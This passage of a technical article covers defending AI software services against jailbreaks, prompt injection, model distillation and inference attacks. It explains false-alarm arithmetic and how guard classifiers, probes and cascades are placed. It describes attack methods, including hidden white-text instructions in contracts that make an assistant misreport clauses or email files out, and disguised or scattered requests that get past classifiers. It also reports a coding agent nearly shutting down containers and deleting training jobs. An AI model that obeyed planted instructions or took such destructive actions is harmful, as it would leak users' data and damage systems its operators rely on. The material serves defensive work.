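# Detecting and mitigating AI-specific threats in software-as-a-service without degrading performance or user experience

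## AI services shared by many customers, the attacks on them, and the cost of defence

Software as a service is software that a company runs centrally and its customers use over the internet. Under the standard definition, from *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), the customer reaches the application through a browser or a programming interface and does not manage the servers, storage or operating systems beneath it. Mell and Grance also describe how providers pool their machines to serve many customers, reassigning capacity as demand shifts. Each customer organisation is called a tenant.

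AI features often involve another company. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a common pattern in which a few large general-purpose models support a wide range of products, and different organisations train the model and build the product. The model provider runs the model, and the application company builds a product on a model that it rents or hosts.

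Ordinary security tools look for stolen passwords, malicious code and broken access rules, but attacks on AI services may involve none of these. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, describes a copying campaign whose operators manipulated exchanges with the model without breaking encryption or compromising a database.

The running example is an invented company that sells a contract-review assistant to 2,000 business tenants and rents its language model from a model provider. A user uploads a contract, asks a question about it, and gets an answer that draws on the tenant's own earlier contracts. The company handles 1,000,000 requests a day, an average of 500 per tenant. Across all tenants, that averages about 12 requests a second, with a much higher peak in office hours.

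### The path of one request

Suppose a lawyer at one tenant asks which clauses in a supplier's contract carry penalties. Sign-in ties the request to a person and a tenant. A defence at this stage can use the account's age, the payment method and the device, but not the text of the question. The request then reaches the gateway, which all traffic passes through. Gateways count requests and enforce limits, so controls on volume, timing and network address belong there.

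Next, an input check can examine the request itself. This is usually a guard classifier, a separate, smaller model that classifies requests as allowed or blocked. Its input is the text of one request and perhaps the earlier turns of the conversation.

The application then searches the tenant's stored contracts and adds the relevant passages to the prompt beside the lawyer's question. Any check that ran before retrieval did not cover those passages, so screening them requires another check afterwards. The application company must also enforce the boundary between tenants during the search, because if the search returns another firm's contract, that firm's text is in the prompt before the model produces any output.

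The assembled prompt goes to the model provider and waits in a queue for free hardware. Providers process many customers' requests together and may reuse stored computation when two prompts begin the same way, which saves money but can leak information through response times. A defence at the queue controls which customers' requests are processed together and which can share stored computation, and it can do so without reading any text. The model then runs, and its safety training takes effect. At this stage the provider has access to material that customers may never get, such as the probabilities used to choose each word and the model's reasoning before its answer. This is called protected reasoning because providers hide it or show only a summary.

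An output check can use both the question and the answer, so it has more information than an input check. But it conflicts with streaming, in which a service sends an answer piece by piece as the model produces it so that the user can start reading early. A check that needs the whole answer delays all of it until the end, while a check on fragments may cut off an answer that the user has half read. OpenAI's customers can encounter either problem. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers, the company may delay streaming for a user who is potentially violating its policies until additional checks finish, and if they fail the user sees nothing. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, some customers can get an error in the middle of a stream.

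The last place to detect attacks is the log. This detection is offline, analysing traffic after the response has gone out, so it adds no delay and can use past requests. Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, calls a single request "almost information-free in isolation". One prompt that trips a safety filter could come from a curious researcher, a typo or the first probe of an attack. Evidence builds up over a session, as refusals accumulate or the gaps between requests prove suspiciously regular. The drawback is that the attacker already has the answers by the time the pattern is clear.

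### Three families of attack

What the attacker gains separates the families.

**Adversarial input** is text, an image or a file crafted to make a model break its rules or act against its user. Vassilev and colleagues trace the weakness to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel, so text that a model should only summarise can work as a command. They compare this to SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a field meant for data. When the attacker is the user, they call the attack direct prompting. One kind is a jailbreak, which gets round restrictions on harmful output. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants the text in a web page, email or document that the model will process later, and the user is often the victim.

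In **model extraction**, an attacker queries a model to copy its abilities or parameters. Vassilev and colleagues report that an exact copy is out of reach, but attackers can settle for a model that performs about as well. The usual method is distillation, which means training another model on the first one's outputs. Distillation has many legitimate uses, and AI laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller and cheaper ones, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) points out. It becomes an attack when the model's owner has not authorised it. RAND's *Model Extraction* rates the difficulty of extraction as low to moderate and notes that attackers can also use the copy to rehearse attacks in private before targeting the original.

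In an **inference attack**, the attacker deduces private data from a system's answers or behaviour. (Engineers also use "inference" to mean running a model.) In membership inference, for example, the attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. If the contract assistant's model had been trained on customers' contracts, a successful attack could reveal that a deal between two companies exists. Other inference attacks target documents that customers have stored, or draw conclusions from how long the service takes to respond.

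Vassilev and colleagues classify model extraction as a privacy compromise, alongside membership inference. When choosing defences, it is better to treat the two separately because they have different victims and remedies. Differential privacy mathematically limits how much an output can reveal about any single training record, so it protects against membership inference. It offers no guarantee against extraction because it does not limit what outputs reveal about the model itself.

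Much abuse falls outside all three families. Lee's list of malicious sessions also includes request floods, fake-account farms and stolen keys, for which rate limits and key rotation are familiar defences.

### Cases that are hard to classify

A customer measuring the model's quality may send thousands of templated questions through the programming interface at machine speed, as a distiller does. In Lee's simulator, a distiller makes about 33 requests per session and runs four sessions a day, against 25 requests and five sessions for a heavy but honest user, and their safety scores are nearly identical. Five features separate them. The distiller uses the programming interface far more (95% against 25%), spaces its requests more evenly, varies its phrasing less, repeats the same query structures and moves into new subject matter faster (a coverage score of about 0.50 against 0.20). A benchmark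 run would probably resemble the distiller on most of these features. Lee chose the figures for the simulator, so they illustrate the problem but do not measure it.

No check along the request path can observe whether a customer is scoring the model's answers for a benchmark or training on them to distil the model. The requests can still offer clues. A benchmark has a fixed set of questions and ends, whereas in the campaigns that Anthropic describes, variations on one prompt arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow capability. For a lone account with a plausible purpose, asking the customer makes more sense than blocking, although a distiller can lie.

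Resellers are hard to classify because one account may carry thousands of users, most of them honest, yet its volume alone would look alarming. The contract assistant, for example, can appear to the model provider as a single customer sending a million requests a day. But a reseller can also conceal an attack. Anthropic found one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. According to a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies from three US security agencies (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), some third-party aggregators automatically obscure information about their users. Because a reseller account as a whole belongs to no single family, the provider has to classify the end users behind it, which it can do only if it can tell them apart.

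A lawyer may paste in a contract from the other side without knowing that it contains a line in white text telling the assistant to describe the liability clause as standard. This is adversarial input, but the attacker has never signed in, and banning the lawyer's account would punish the victim. The hidden line could also tell the assistant to send the tenant's other contracts to an outside address. That is still adversarial input rather than an inference attack, because the attacker took control of the model and used it to fetch the private data instead of deducing it. The useful defences are therefore those against hijacking: screening the document, and limiting what the assistant can send and where.

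### What defence costs

**Delay** is the effect of defence that users notice first. Two measures matter, time to first token and tail latency. Time to first token is the wait between sending a request and seeing the first piece of the answer. Tail latency is the delay of the slowest requests, which an average can hide. P99 is the delay that 99% of requests stay under, and P95 is the same for 95%. At a million requests a day, 10,000 are slower than P99. If slow requests fall at random, a lawyer who sends 50 requests in a day has about a 40% chance of hitting at least one.

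An inline check is one that a request must pass before the user sees a result. If it runs before the model, its running time adds to the user's wait. Running the check and the model at the same time avoids most of this delay, but the service then computes answers to requests that it goes on to refuse.

Providers can thus trade some computing capacity for less delay, or the reverse. Running a guard classifier on every request and response would add two million model runs a day for the contract assistant, though of a smaller model. Some defences need far more computation. Vassilev and colleagues describe one that runs several randomly altered copies of each prompt and combines the answers, which may also make the answers worse. With five copies, a million requests would require five million model runs.

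**False-positive rates** need a stated unit (requests, sessions or accounts), because wrongly blocking an account does far more harm than wrongly refusing a request. OpenAI acknowledges that its cybersecurity safeguards occasionally flag legitimate research or defensive work, and customers can appeal. Its *Safety checks* describes a harsher measure, a block on an individual user, which OpenAI states it cannot currently lift. Wrong blocks can also cost customers money. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reported that Anthropic puts the false-positive rate of its extraction classifier below 0.1% and charges for the requests it blocks. That rate is presumably a share of requests. Even at that rate, most alarms can be false if attacks are rare enough.

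**Lost or changed features** are easy to overlook because latency charts don't show them. Early evidence in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) suggests that new methods cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. But Anthropic warned that honest developers might need to adjust products that rewrite earlier turns of a conversation or change the available tools midway. A contract assistant that condenses long conversations to save money, for example, rewrites earlier turns.

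Defenders disagree about whether users should be able to notice such changes. The three US agencies recommend subtly altering responses to suspected distillers, which leaves a wrongly suspected customer with worse answers and no explanation. Anthropic tried invisible safeguards on its model Fable 5 but abandoned them. In a statement that Willison (2026) quoted in June, the company called them "the wrong tradeoff" and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to another model. It also explained that invisible safeguards are attractive because attackers can probe visible ones, which therefore take longer to make robust.

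### Who controls which defence

The application company and the model provider have different information and different levers. For a company that rents its model, the split looks roughly like this:

| What a defence needs | Application company | Model provider |
|---|---|---|
| The end user's identity | Holds the sign-in record | Has an identifier, if the application company sends one |
| The tenant's documents | Stores them and decides who may read them | Receives the passages in the prompt |
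| Limits on the assistant's actions | Sets permissions and approves each action | Can train the model to refuse |
| Patterns across many products | Has its own traffic only | Can compare traffic from all its customers |
| Reasoning and word probabilities | Gets what the provider returns | Decides what to return |
| Shared hardware and stored computation | Has little or no control | Sets the rules for sharing |

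A company that hosts its own model has both columns to look after.

The first row has large consequences. OpenAI asks application companies to attach a safety identifier to each request, a stable code for one end user, scrambled so that it does not reveal a name or email address. For visitors who have not logged in, OpenAI's *Safety best practices* suggests a session code instead. Intermediaries can pass these codes along, and Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains how to do so for several model providers. The codes are optional, but omitting them is risky. If OpenAI's systems detect enough suspicious cybersecurity activity in an organisation's traffic, OpenAI may suspend only the user responsible if it has an identifier, or the whole organisation if it does not. Without identifiers, one reckless user of the contract assistant could take 2,000 tenants offline. Even with them, only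 the application company can stop a blocked user from opening a new account.

The application company has most of the control over actions. OpenAI tells developers whose systems can take sensitive cybersecurity actions to review each proposed action before it runs, and to refuse the action if the review is unavailable. It treats that review as separate from its own safeguards. The contract assistant's owner would be unwise to expect the model provider to notice that the assistant is emailing contracts to the wrong address.

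Some customers arrange for the provider to keep none of their data, as companies that handle confidential contracts might. OpenAI adds checks on individual requests for these customers, presumably because offline detection has little to analyse without logs. The customers get more confidentiality, but their answers are more likely to stop halfway.

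## Why rare attacks produce many false alarms

When attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even with a false-positive rate below 0.1%, like that of Anthropic's extraction classifier, because false positives from the much larger volume of benign activity can outnumber the attacks detected.

The base rate is the share of traffic made up of attacks. Recall is the share of attacks that raise an alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of legitimate traffic that raises one. Precision is the share of alarms caused by real attacks. A tester can measure recall on a set of attacks and the false-positive rate on a separate set of legitimate traffic, whatever the size of each set, but precision also depends on the base rate.

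Bayes' rule connects the four. Write π for the base rate, R for recall and F for the false-positive rate. Attacks that raise an alarm make up πR of all traffic, and honest requests that raise one make up (1 − π)F, so

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Suppose 100 of the contract assistant's 1,000,000 daily requests are attacks, and a guard classifier has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. It catches 95 attacks and flags 9,999 honest requests, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. At five minutes per alarm, reviewing a day's alarms would take about 840 hours, or more than 100 full-time staff. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% leaves about 1,000 false alarms and raises precision to nearly 9%. Raising recall to 100% instead would add five true alarms and barely change precision.

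Precision at 95% recall comes out as follows:

| Base rate | 1% false positives | 0.1% false positives | 0.01% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (the running example) | 0.9% | 8.7% | 49% |
| 0.1% | 8.7% | 49% | 90% |
| 1% | 49% | 91% | 99% |
| 8% | 89% | 99% | 99.9% |

As a rule of thumb, half the alarms are real once the false-positive rate is as low as the base rate.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) argues that software that looks for break-ins to computer systems will produce many false alarms when attacks are rare. Its example is a small office whose machines write 1,000,000 log records a day, 20 of them traces of two intrusions. Even a detector that flagged all 20 would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson also expected staff to stop trusting a system if half its alarms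 were false, but relied on evidence from power stations and paper mills because nobody had tested this in computer security.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected a coding agent's commands, one of which was clearly dangerous. The testers caught the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Reviewing approval prompts differs from reviewing security alarms, but both require a person to find one bad case among many harmless ones.

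Nobody knows the contract assistant's real base rate, and published guesses vary widely. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can predict harmful behaviour, assumes that malicious queries make up about 8% of real use. Lee assumes between 0.01% and 5% for a platform whose payment and identity checks deter casual abuse. With guesses this far apart, it is sensible to report precision across a plausible range of base rates, as *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) advises.

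Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven tests of detectors for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as email. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases, and no test varied that share. One of their own detectors ranked a random attacked session above a random legitimate one 88% of the time, but at a 2% attack rate it would raise 12.2 false alarms for every true one. Precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks, also depended on the kind of legitimate traffic. It was 11.7% against ordinary sessions alone and 3.9% against only legitimate sessions that resemble attacks (hard negatives). A tenant whose lawyers negotiate penetration-testing contracts would probably produce many such sessions.

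### Errors add up over a session

An agent may make dozens of calls to finish one task. If a check with a 0.1% false-positive rate runs on each of 50 calls, a legitimate session has a 4.9% chance of being interrupted at least once (1 − 0.999^50). *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines false-alarm risk as this chance that any step of a safe sequence raises an alarm.

The 4.9% figure assumes that errors are independent, but checks within a session cover the same user, the same documents and much of the same conversation, so whatever caused a false alarm on one call is probably still present on the next. If each session triggered either every check or none, only 0.1% of sessions would have false alarms, but each of those would have 50. Real traffic falls somewhere between these two cases. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, set a check to flag 5% of harmless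 calls and found at least one flag in 59% of sessions where the agent did nothing wrong. If errors were independent, the figure would be 69% for a typical session of 23 calls. A company that wants to limit interrupted sessions therefore has to measure the share of sessions interrupted, because it can't be calculated from the rate per call alone.

When false alarms cluster on certain users, fewer people are affected, but each of them is interrupted more often. A lawyer with an unusual specialism could be interrupted all day even if the average number of interruptions per user is low.

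How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after a flag. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reviews the actions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A quick first check flags actions, and a slower second check reviews the flagged ones. After both checks, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls. At that rate, 18% of sessions with 50 independent calls would have at least one wrongful block. The session therefore continues after a block. The agent receives the reason and tries another approach, and a person is brought in only after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, which uses the system, had a block, though some of those blocks were presumably correct.

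### When to block a single request

The arithmetic supports a general argument against blocking single requests on suspicion:

1. Attacks are a tiny share of requests.
2. One request contains too little evidence to bring the false-positive rate down to that share.
3. Most alarms about single requests are therefore false.
4. Each false block costs an honest user an answer.
5. One attacking request that gets through does little harm, because the attack needs many.
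6. A service should therefore log doubtful requests and wait for a pattern.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that when few users are hackers, acting on every signal is expensive, but ignoring signals makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise.

Model extraction fits the argument best. A distiller needs thousands of answers, and one more is worth almost nothing.

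Some evidence also suggests that single requests contain too little information to identify an attack. *NEXUS* (2026) reports tests of a safety system for tool-using agents on sessions in which an attack unfolds over several turns. The system caught none of the 95 critical turns when it judged each turn alone. It caught all 95 when it kept a record of the session: which data the agent had exposed, which permissions it had gathered, how often it had attempted something unsafe and what it had spent. It flagged none of 25 legitimate sessions. But the researchers wrote the sessions themselves, and with so few legitimate ones, an actual false-positive rate of almost 14% would still be consistent with the result.

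The argument fails when a single request does the damage. If a hidden line in a contract makes the assistant email a tenant's other contracts to a stranger, a pattern detected a week later can help investigators but can't prevent the leak. Accidents can be just as sudden. Anthropic reports that its classifier stopped Claude from shutting down processes across roughly two thousand software containers and from making deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors.

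Attacks may also be less rare at the points where damage happens. Suppose the contract assistant sends 2,000 emails a day to new addresses, and hijackers cause 20 of them. The base rate is now 1%, so a classifier with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate raises 19 true alarms and about 20 false ones. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, which is about fraud by synthetic voices and faces, makes the same case for checking only high-value decisions.

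A service can also make false alarms less disruptive, for example by asking a lawyer to confirm a recipient, which takes seconds. OpenAI decides which requests get its slower additional checks partly based on the account's recent activity. This in effect replaces the base rate of attacks among all customers with the rate among customers who have behaved similarly to the account holder.

Waiting for more evidence makes sense only against attacks that need many requests. An action that could do lasting harm needs a check before it runs, even if most of the resulting alarms are false.

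### What judging sessions or accounts gains

Grouping requests by user makes attacks less rare only if the attacks come from enough different users. Say the contract assistant's million requests come from 40,000 users who make 25 each. If 100 different users send one attack each, 0.25% of users are attackers. If four users send them all, the share is 0.01%, the same as for requests. Grouping more reliably reduces the number of decisions that can be wrong. A 1% false-positive rate per user means about 400 false alarms a day, compared with 10,000 at the same rate per request.

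Each decision also uses more evidence. A flag from a classifier with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate multiplies the odds of an attack by 95. Suppose one session in 10,000 consists entirely of attacking requests. After one flag, the chance that a session is an attack is about 1%. After two in a row it is 47%, and after three it is 99%. These figures again assume that the classifier's errors are independent. If one unusual contract triggers all three flags, they may provide little more evidence than a single flag. A different kind of evidence, such as timing or payment details, adds more than another flag from the same classifier.

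Longer windows delay detection. In Lee's simulator, the accounts in a distillation campaign behave like casual users for about ten days on average, then probe the model for three to ten days and extract answers for a median of 33 days. Longer windows also make it harder to tell when an attack began, so Lee judges sessions rather than whole accounts and adds a summary of each account's previous seven days. Attackers can also divide the work so that no single account looks busy; Lee's distillation campaigns use about 12 accounts on average.

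Under its cybersecurity safeguards, OpenAI restricts an individual end user only after human review and warnings. This adds further delay but reduces mistaken restrictions.

### How bad labels distort a detector's score

Measuring any of these rates requires knowing which alarms were right. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) warns that the share of requests a system blocks is not an estimate of its errors, and that estimating them requires examples with known labels or independently reviewed samples. For the contract assistant, reviewers could estimate false positives by reading a few hundred alarms. Misses are much harder to find. At 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, there are five missed attacks among 990,000 unflagged requests, and a reviewer who read 10,000 of those requests at random would probably find none. The company would have to plant its own attacks, and this would measure recall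 only on attacks that its testers thought of.

Lee found no public dataset of labelled attacks on language-model services, and so used a simulation to study how much labels matter. Providers have little reason to release such data, because it would reveal how many attacks got through and help attackers work out what triggers detection. The simulator generates attack campaigns with different goals and levels of skill. Accounts in a campaign share devices and network addresses, and they adapt when the provider restricts them. Lee trained gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard method for tabular data, to classify sessions as benign or as one of eight types of attack. The test used later sessions from accounts that were not in the training data.

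Lee scored the same detector against three sets of labels. True labels exist only because the traffic is simulated. Confirmed labels come from investigations, typically 14 to 90 days after the session, and cover only some attackers. The detector learned from operational labels, the kind a real team mostly has. These are a delayed record of the decisions made by the team's own system, including wrong suspensions, missed attackers and misnamed attacks. Lee applied these errors to whole accounts because an analyst who decides that an account is malicious does not treat each session as a separate case.

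| Labels used for scoring | Sessions labelled as attacks | Area under the precision-recall curve | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | 1.47% | 0.313 | 37.9% |
| Confirmed | 0.70% | 0.609 | 80.1% |
| True | 3.22% | 0.993 | 99.3% |

The area under the precision-recall curve averages precision over every level of recall. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores roughly the base rate. The detector's output is identical in all three rows. When it flags an attacker whom nobody caught, the alarm is correct but counts as a mistake under the operational labels. Distillation is especially prone to this, because in Lee's setup only 10% of distillation sessions ever get a label, after a median of about 90 days.

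A team with poor labels could therefore discard a good detector or excuse a bad one, because it cannot tell which it has without true labels. Rare attacks would also still produce many false alarms, despite the score of 0.993. At a 1% false-positive rate, 77% of the alarms were real because 3.22% of sessions were attacks. If one session in 10,000 were an attack, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 1%.

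The rarity of attacks also makes it hard to identify their type. Because about 98% of sessions are benign, choosing the most probable class means labeling nearly every ambiguous session "benign". The detector ranked distillation and jailbreak sessions well but almost never labeled them correctly. Lee's best rule accepts "benign" only at a probability of 95% or more. Otherwise, it picks the attack type whose probability exceeds its own threshold by the largest factor.

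Lee measured the result by F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. F1 rose from 0.00 to 0.65 for distillation and from 0.01 to 0.83 for jailbreaks, and the average over all nine classes rose from 0.295 to 0.489. But F1 fell from 0.62 to 0.51 for request floods and from 0.48 to 0.38 for fake-account farms, and it stayed near zero for misuse of agents. A different rule, which accepted "benign" at 65% and otherwise chose the most probable attack, raised F1 to 0.70 for fake-account farms but left it at 0.02 for distillation. A team would have to choose its rule based on which attacks it most wants to identify.

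Synthetic traffic cannot show how often real customers attack or what a detector's error rates would be on real customers' traffic. Lee's detector also relied on many of the attack signs built into the simulator, such as heavy volume, broad coverage of topics and shared devices. Lee does not establish how circular this makes the result. The simulated attackers also never switch to another type of attack, though real attackers might.

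Abbasi and colleagues show that synthetic data can mislead. Their text classifier, trained on synthetic agent sessions, ranked attacks above legitimate sessions 99.9% of the time on test data from the same source, but only 52% of the time, about the same as chance, on recorded agent runs from another benchmark. It relied partly on the string "2026", which appeared in 74% of the benign training sessions and 5% of the attacked ones. AlignmentCheck, which uses a general-purpose language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request, was not trained on either benchmark and ranked attacks higher 93% of the time on the recorded runs. Still, with the openly available model they tested, only about one in ten of its alarms would be real at a 2% attack rate.

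### Setting a threshold from the costs of errors

Many classifiers output a probability, and someone has to decide how high it must be before the service acts. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the standard answer, which is to take whichever action has the lower expected cost. Let p be the probability that a request is an attack, M the cost of a miss and A the cost of a false alarm, and treat correct decisions as free. Letting the request through costs pM on average and stopping it costs (1 − p)A, so stopping it is worthwhile when

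p ≥ A / (A + M)

If a wrongly refused answer costs a lawyer $5 of time and each extra answer a distiller collects costs the model's owner a cent, the threshold for refusing is 99.8%, so the service should almost never refuse. If confirming an outgoing email costs $2 and a leaked contract costs $20,000, the threshold for asking for confirmation is only about 0.01%. That could justify confirming every email to a new address, but people who have to confirm everything stop reading the prompts, as Anthropic's testers did.

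Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate. The possible loss depends on the size of the payment, so the threshold should vary from case to case. Likewise, an email with one standard form attached should have a higher threshold than one with a tenant's whole archive attached.

The rule works only if p reflects the real base rate. A classifier trained on equal numbers of attacks and honest requests will greatly overstate p. Elkan derives a correction that multiplies the classifier's odds by the real odds of an attack and divides by the odds in the training data. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a score of 99% from this classifier, or odds of 99 to 1, becomes a probability of about 1%. The correction assumes that attacks and honest requests each look the same as they did in training, which may not hold, given the results on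 hard negatives.

The harm from a missed attack is usually the hardest number to estimate. A wrongly refused answer wastes a few minutes, but the damage from a competitor copying the model or a leak of personal data is difficult to quantify. A team that cannot estimate it can work backwards from the threshold it already uses. Acting only when an attack is at least 99% likely is right if a false alarm does 99 times as much harm as a miss. That ratio may be reasonable for a chatbot's answers, but it is very hard to defend for emails carrying other people's contracts.

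## Screening requests and responses for adversarial inputs

For adversarial input, the score that a threshold acts on usually comes from a guard classifier. The classifier has to look for different things depending on who is attacking whom. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which tests published defences, distinguishes jailbreaks, which go against the intent of the model's designer, from prompt injections, which go against the intent of the user. Jailbreaks usually seek forbidden content, so a classifier can look for that content, but an injection may contain nothing forbidden. For example, a lawyer might type "Send a copy to this address" as an ordinary request, but the same sentence is an attack if a supplier has hidden it in a contract.

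Jailbreak detection is hardest when a lawful question concerns illegal activity. *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) gives the example of a person asking whether posting radical slogans on foreign platforms is a crime under a certain article of the criminal code. The question uses words associated with an offence, but a careful client might well ask it. A lawyer reviewing supply contracts for explosives would ask many such questions.

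Injection is hard to detect in contracts because they are full of instructions. A clause may tell the recipient to send termination notices to a named address, and a classifier that flagged every instruction would flag most contracts. The classifier has to work out whether an instruction is meant for the parties or the assistant, and a skilled attacker can write a clause that reads either way. A user can also hide an instruction in their own upload to get around the assistant's rules. The text is the same as in an injection, but this is a jailbreak because the account holder is the attacker. A classifier cannot tell who wrote the document, so the service should block the instruction in both cases and leave an investigator to determine who is to blame.

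Attackers also disguise their requests and the model's answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes attacks that scatter the pieces of a forbidden request through harmless text for the model to reassemble, and others that make the model answer in code words, so that the answer looks harmless to anyone who has not read the question. These disguises can also make the model less accurate. One attack lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a hard science test from 74% to 32%, but another lowered it only to 49%, so attackers can probably find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

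### Where the guard can run

If a guard takes 50 ms and the model needs 400 ms to produce its first token (a word or part of a word), running the guard first makes the user wait 450 ms. Running both at once cuts the wait to 400 ms, the time the slower one takes. A guard that takes 800 ms would still add 400 ms. Running in parallel suits answers better than actions because the service can discard an answer that nobody has seen, but it must hold back any email or file change until the guard finishes. A guard against injections also has to run after retrieval.

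A guard can also check the answer as it streams. The classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) predicts after every token whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the service stops the stream once the score passes a threshold. Time to first token barely changes, but the service cannot take back what the user has already read. The software around the classifier needs testing too. In one case, the system kept sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier raised a flag, which at first made it appear that a tester had broken the whole system.

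Some services check tokens in batches instead. If the service holds each batch until it passes the check, the user waits longer for the first text to appear. At 50 tokens a second, a batch of 20 adds about 0.4 seconds.

The guard that needs the least computation reuses the model's own activations, the numbers it computes while producing each token. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers and turns it into a probability of harm. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter guard needs about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many. The probe also adds almost no delay.

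Training such a probe is awkward because each label applies to a whole exchange. A harmful answer and a harmless one may begin with the same sentence, and ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% for that sentence. Cunningham and colleagues give the most weight in training to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm, so the probe can score the harmless opening of a harmful answer as harmless without penalty. They also average the score over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't stop an answer.

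| Placement | Delay before the first token | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model | The guard's full running time | Cannot use the answer |
| In parallel with the model | Only the time by which the guard outlasts the model | Wastes computation on refused requests |
| On streamed output | Almost none token by token, or the time to fill and check one batch | Users may see the start of a refused answer |
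| On internal activations | Almost none | Only the company running the model can do it |

The contract assistant's owner rents the model, so it can use the first three placements but has to rely on the model provider for the fourth.

### Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 and 2026

Sharma and colleagues, at Anthropic, built classifiers to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a dangerous field. They began with a "constitution", a list of permitted subjects, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and restricted ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model wrote example conversations for each subject, which the researchers translated, paraphrased and combined with known jailbreak techniques. They then trained one classifier on requests and another on answers. In automated tests, the model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts with the classifiers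 and 14% without them. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the share of real requests refused by 0.38 percentage points.

Because these classifiers evaluated requests and answers separately, attackers could hide the harm in the connection between them. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the request and answer together. This needed 50% more computation, so they added a smaller model to screen traffic first and sent only the exchanges it flagged, about 10% of traffic, to the larger one. The smaller model was a third of the size but ran on all traffic, so it accounted for 77% of the remaining computation. Replacing it with a probe removed most of that computation. In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to an external classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores decides the outcome.

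| System | Computation, relative to the older pair | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small model, then larger model | 28% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then external classifier | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% computational overhead and cuts the refusal rate by 87%. The 87% is correct relative to the 0.38% rate from 2025, but relative to the 0.073% in the table the drop is about a third, and two of the intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The gain in robustness is uncertain, while the saving in computation is much better established. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the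 final system, and at the previous system's rate they would have found 1.7 on average, so the difference could easily be chance.

A refusal rate of 0.05% would mean 500 refusals a day for the contract assistant. But these classifiers screen only for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and one that covered more subjects would probably refuse more.

### The mean and the tail of a cascade

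Anthropic's final system is a cascade: a cheap check on all traffic that passes only doubtful cases to a costlier one. Suppose the cheap check takes t1, the costly check takes t2, and a share p of requests needs both. Requests that stop at the cheap check take t1 and the others take t1 + t2, so

mean delay = (1 − p) × t1 + p × (t1 + t2) = t1 + p × t2

If a 5 ms check screens every request and escalates 4% of them to a 200 ms check, the mean screening time is 5 + 0.04 × 200 = 13 ms. Of every 100 requests, 96 take 5 ms and four take 205 ms, so P95 is 5 ms and P99 is 205 ms. To keep P99 low, the first check has to escalate fewer than 1% of requests.

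Escalations to the slower check probably don't fall at random. If they did, a lawyer making 25 requests a day would have a 64% chance of at least one. Someone whose specialism triggers the first check might instead wait the full 205 ms every time, and an agent making 50 checked calls in a row on that subject would lose about ten seconds. Running the slower check in parallel with the model would hide most of this delay for answers, but not for actions.

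The formula also implies that a cascade is faster on average than running the second check alone only if p is below 1 − t1/t2, which is impossible when the first check is slower than the second.

### Recent fast designs

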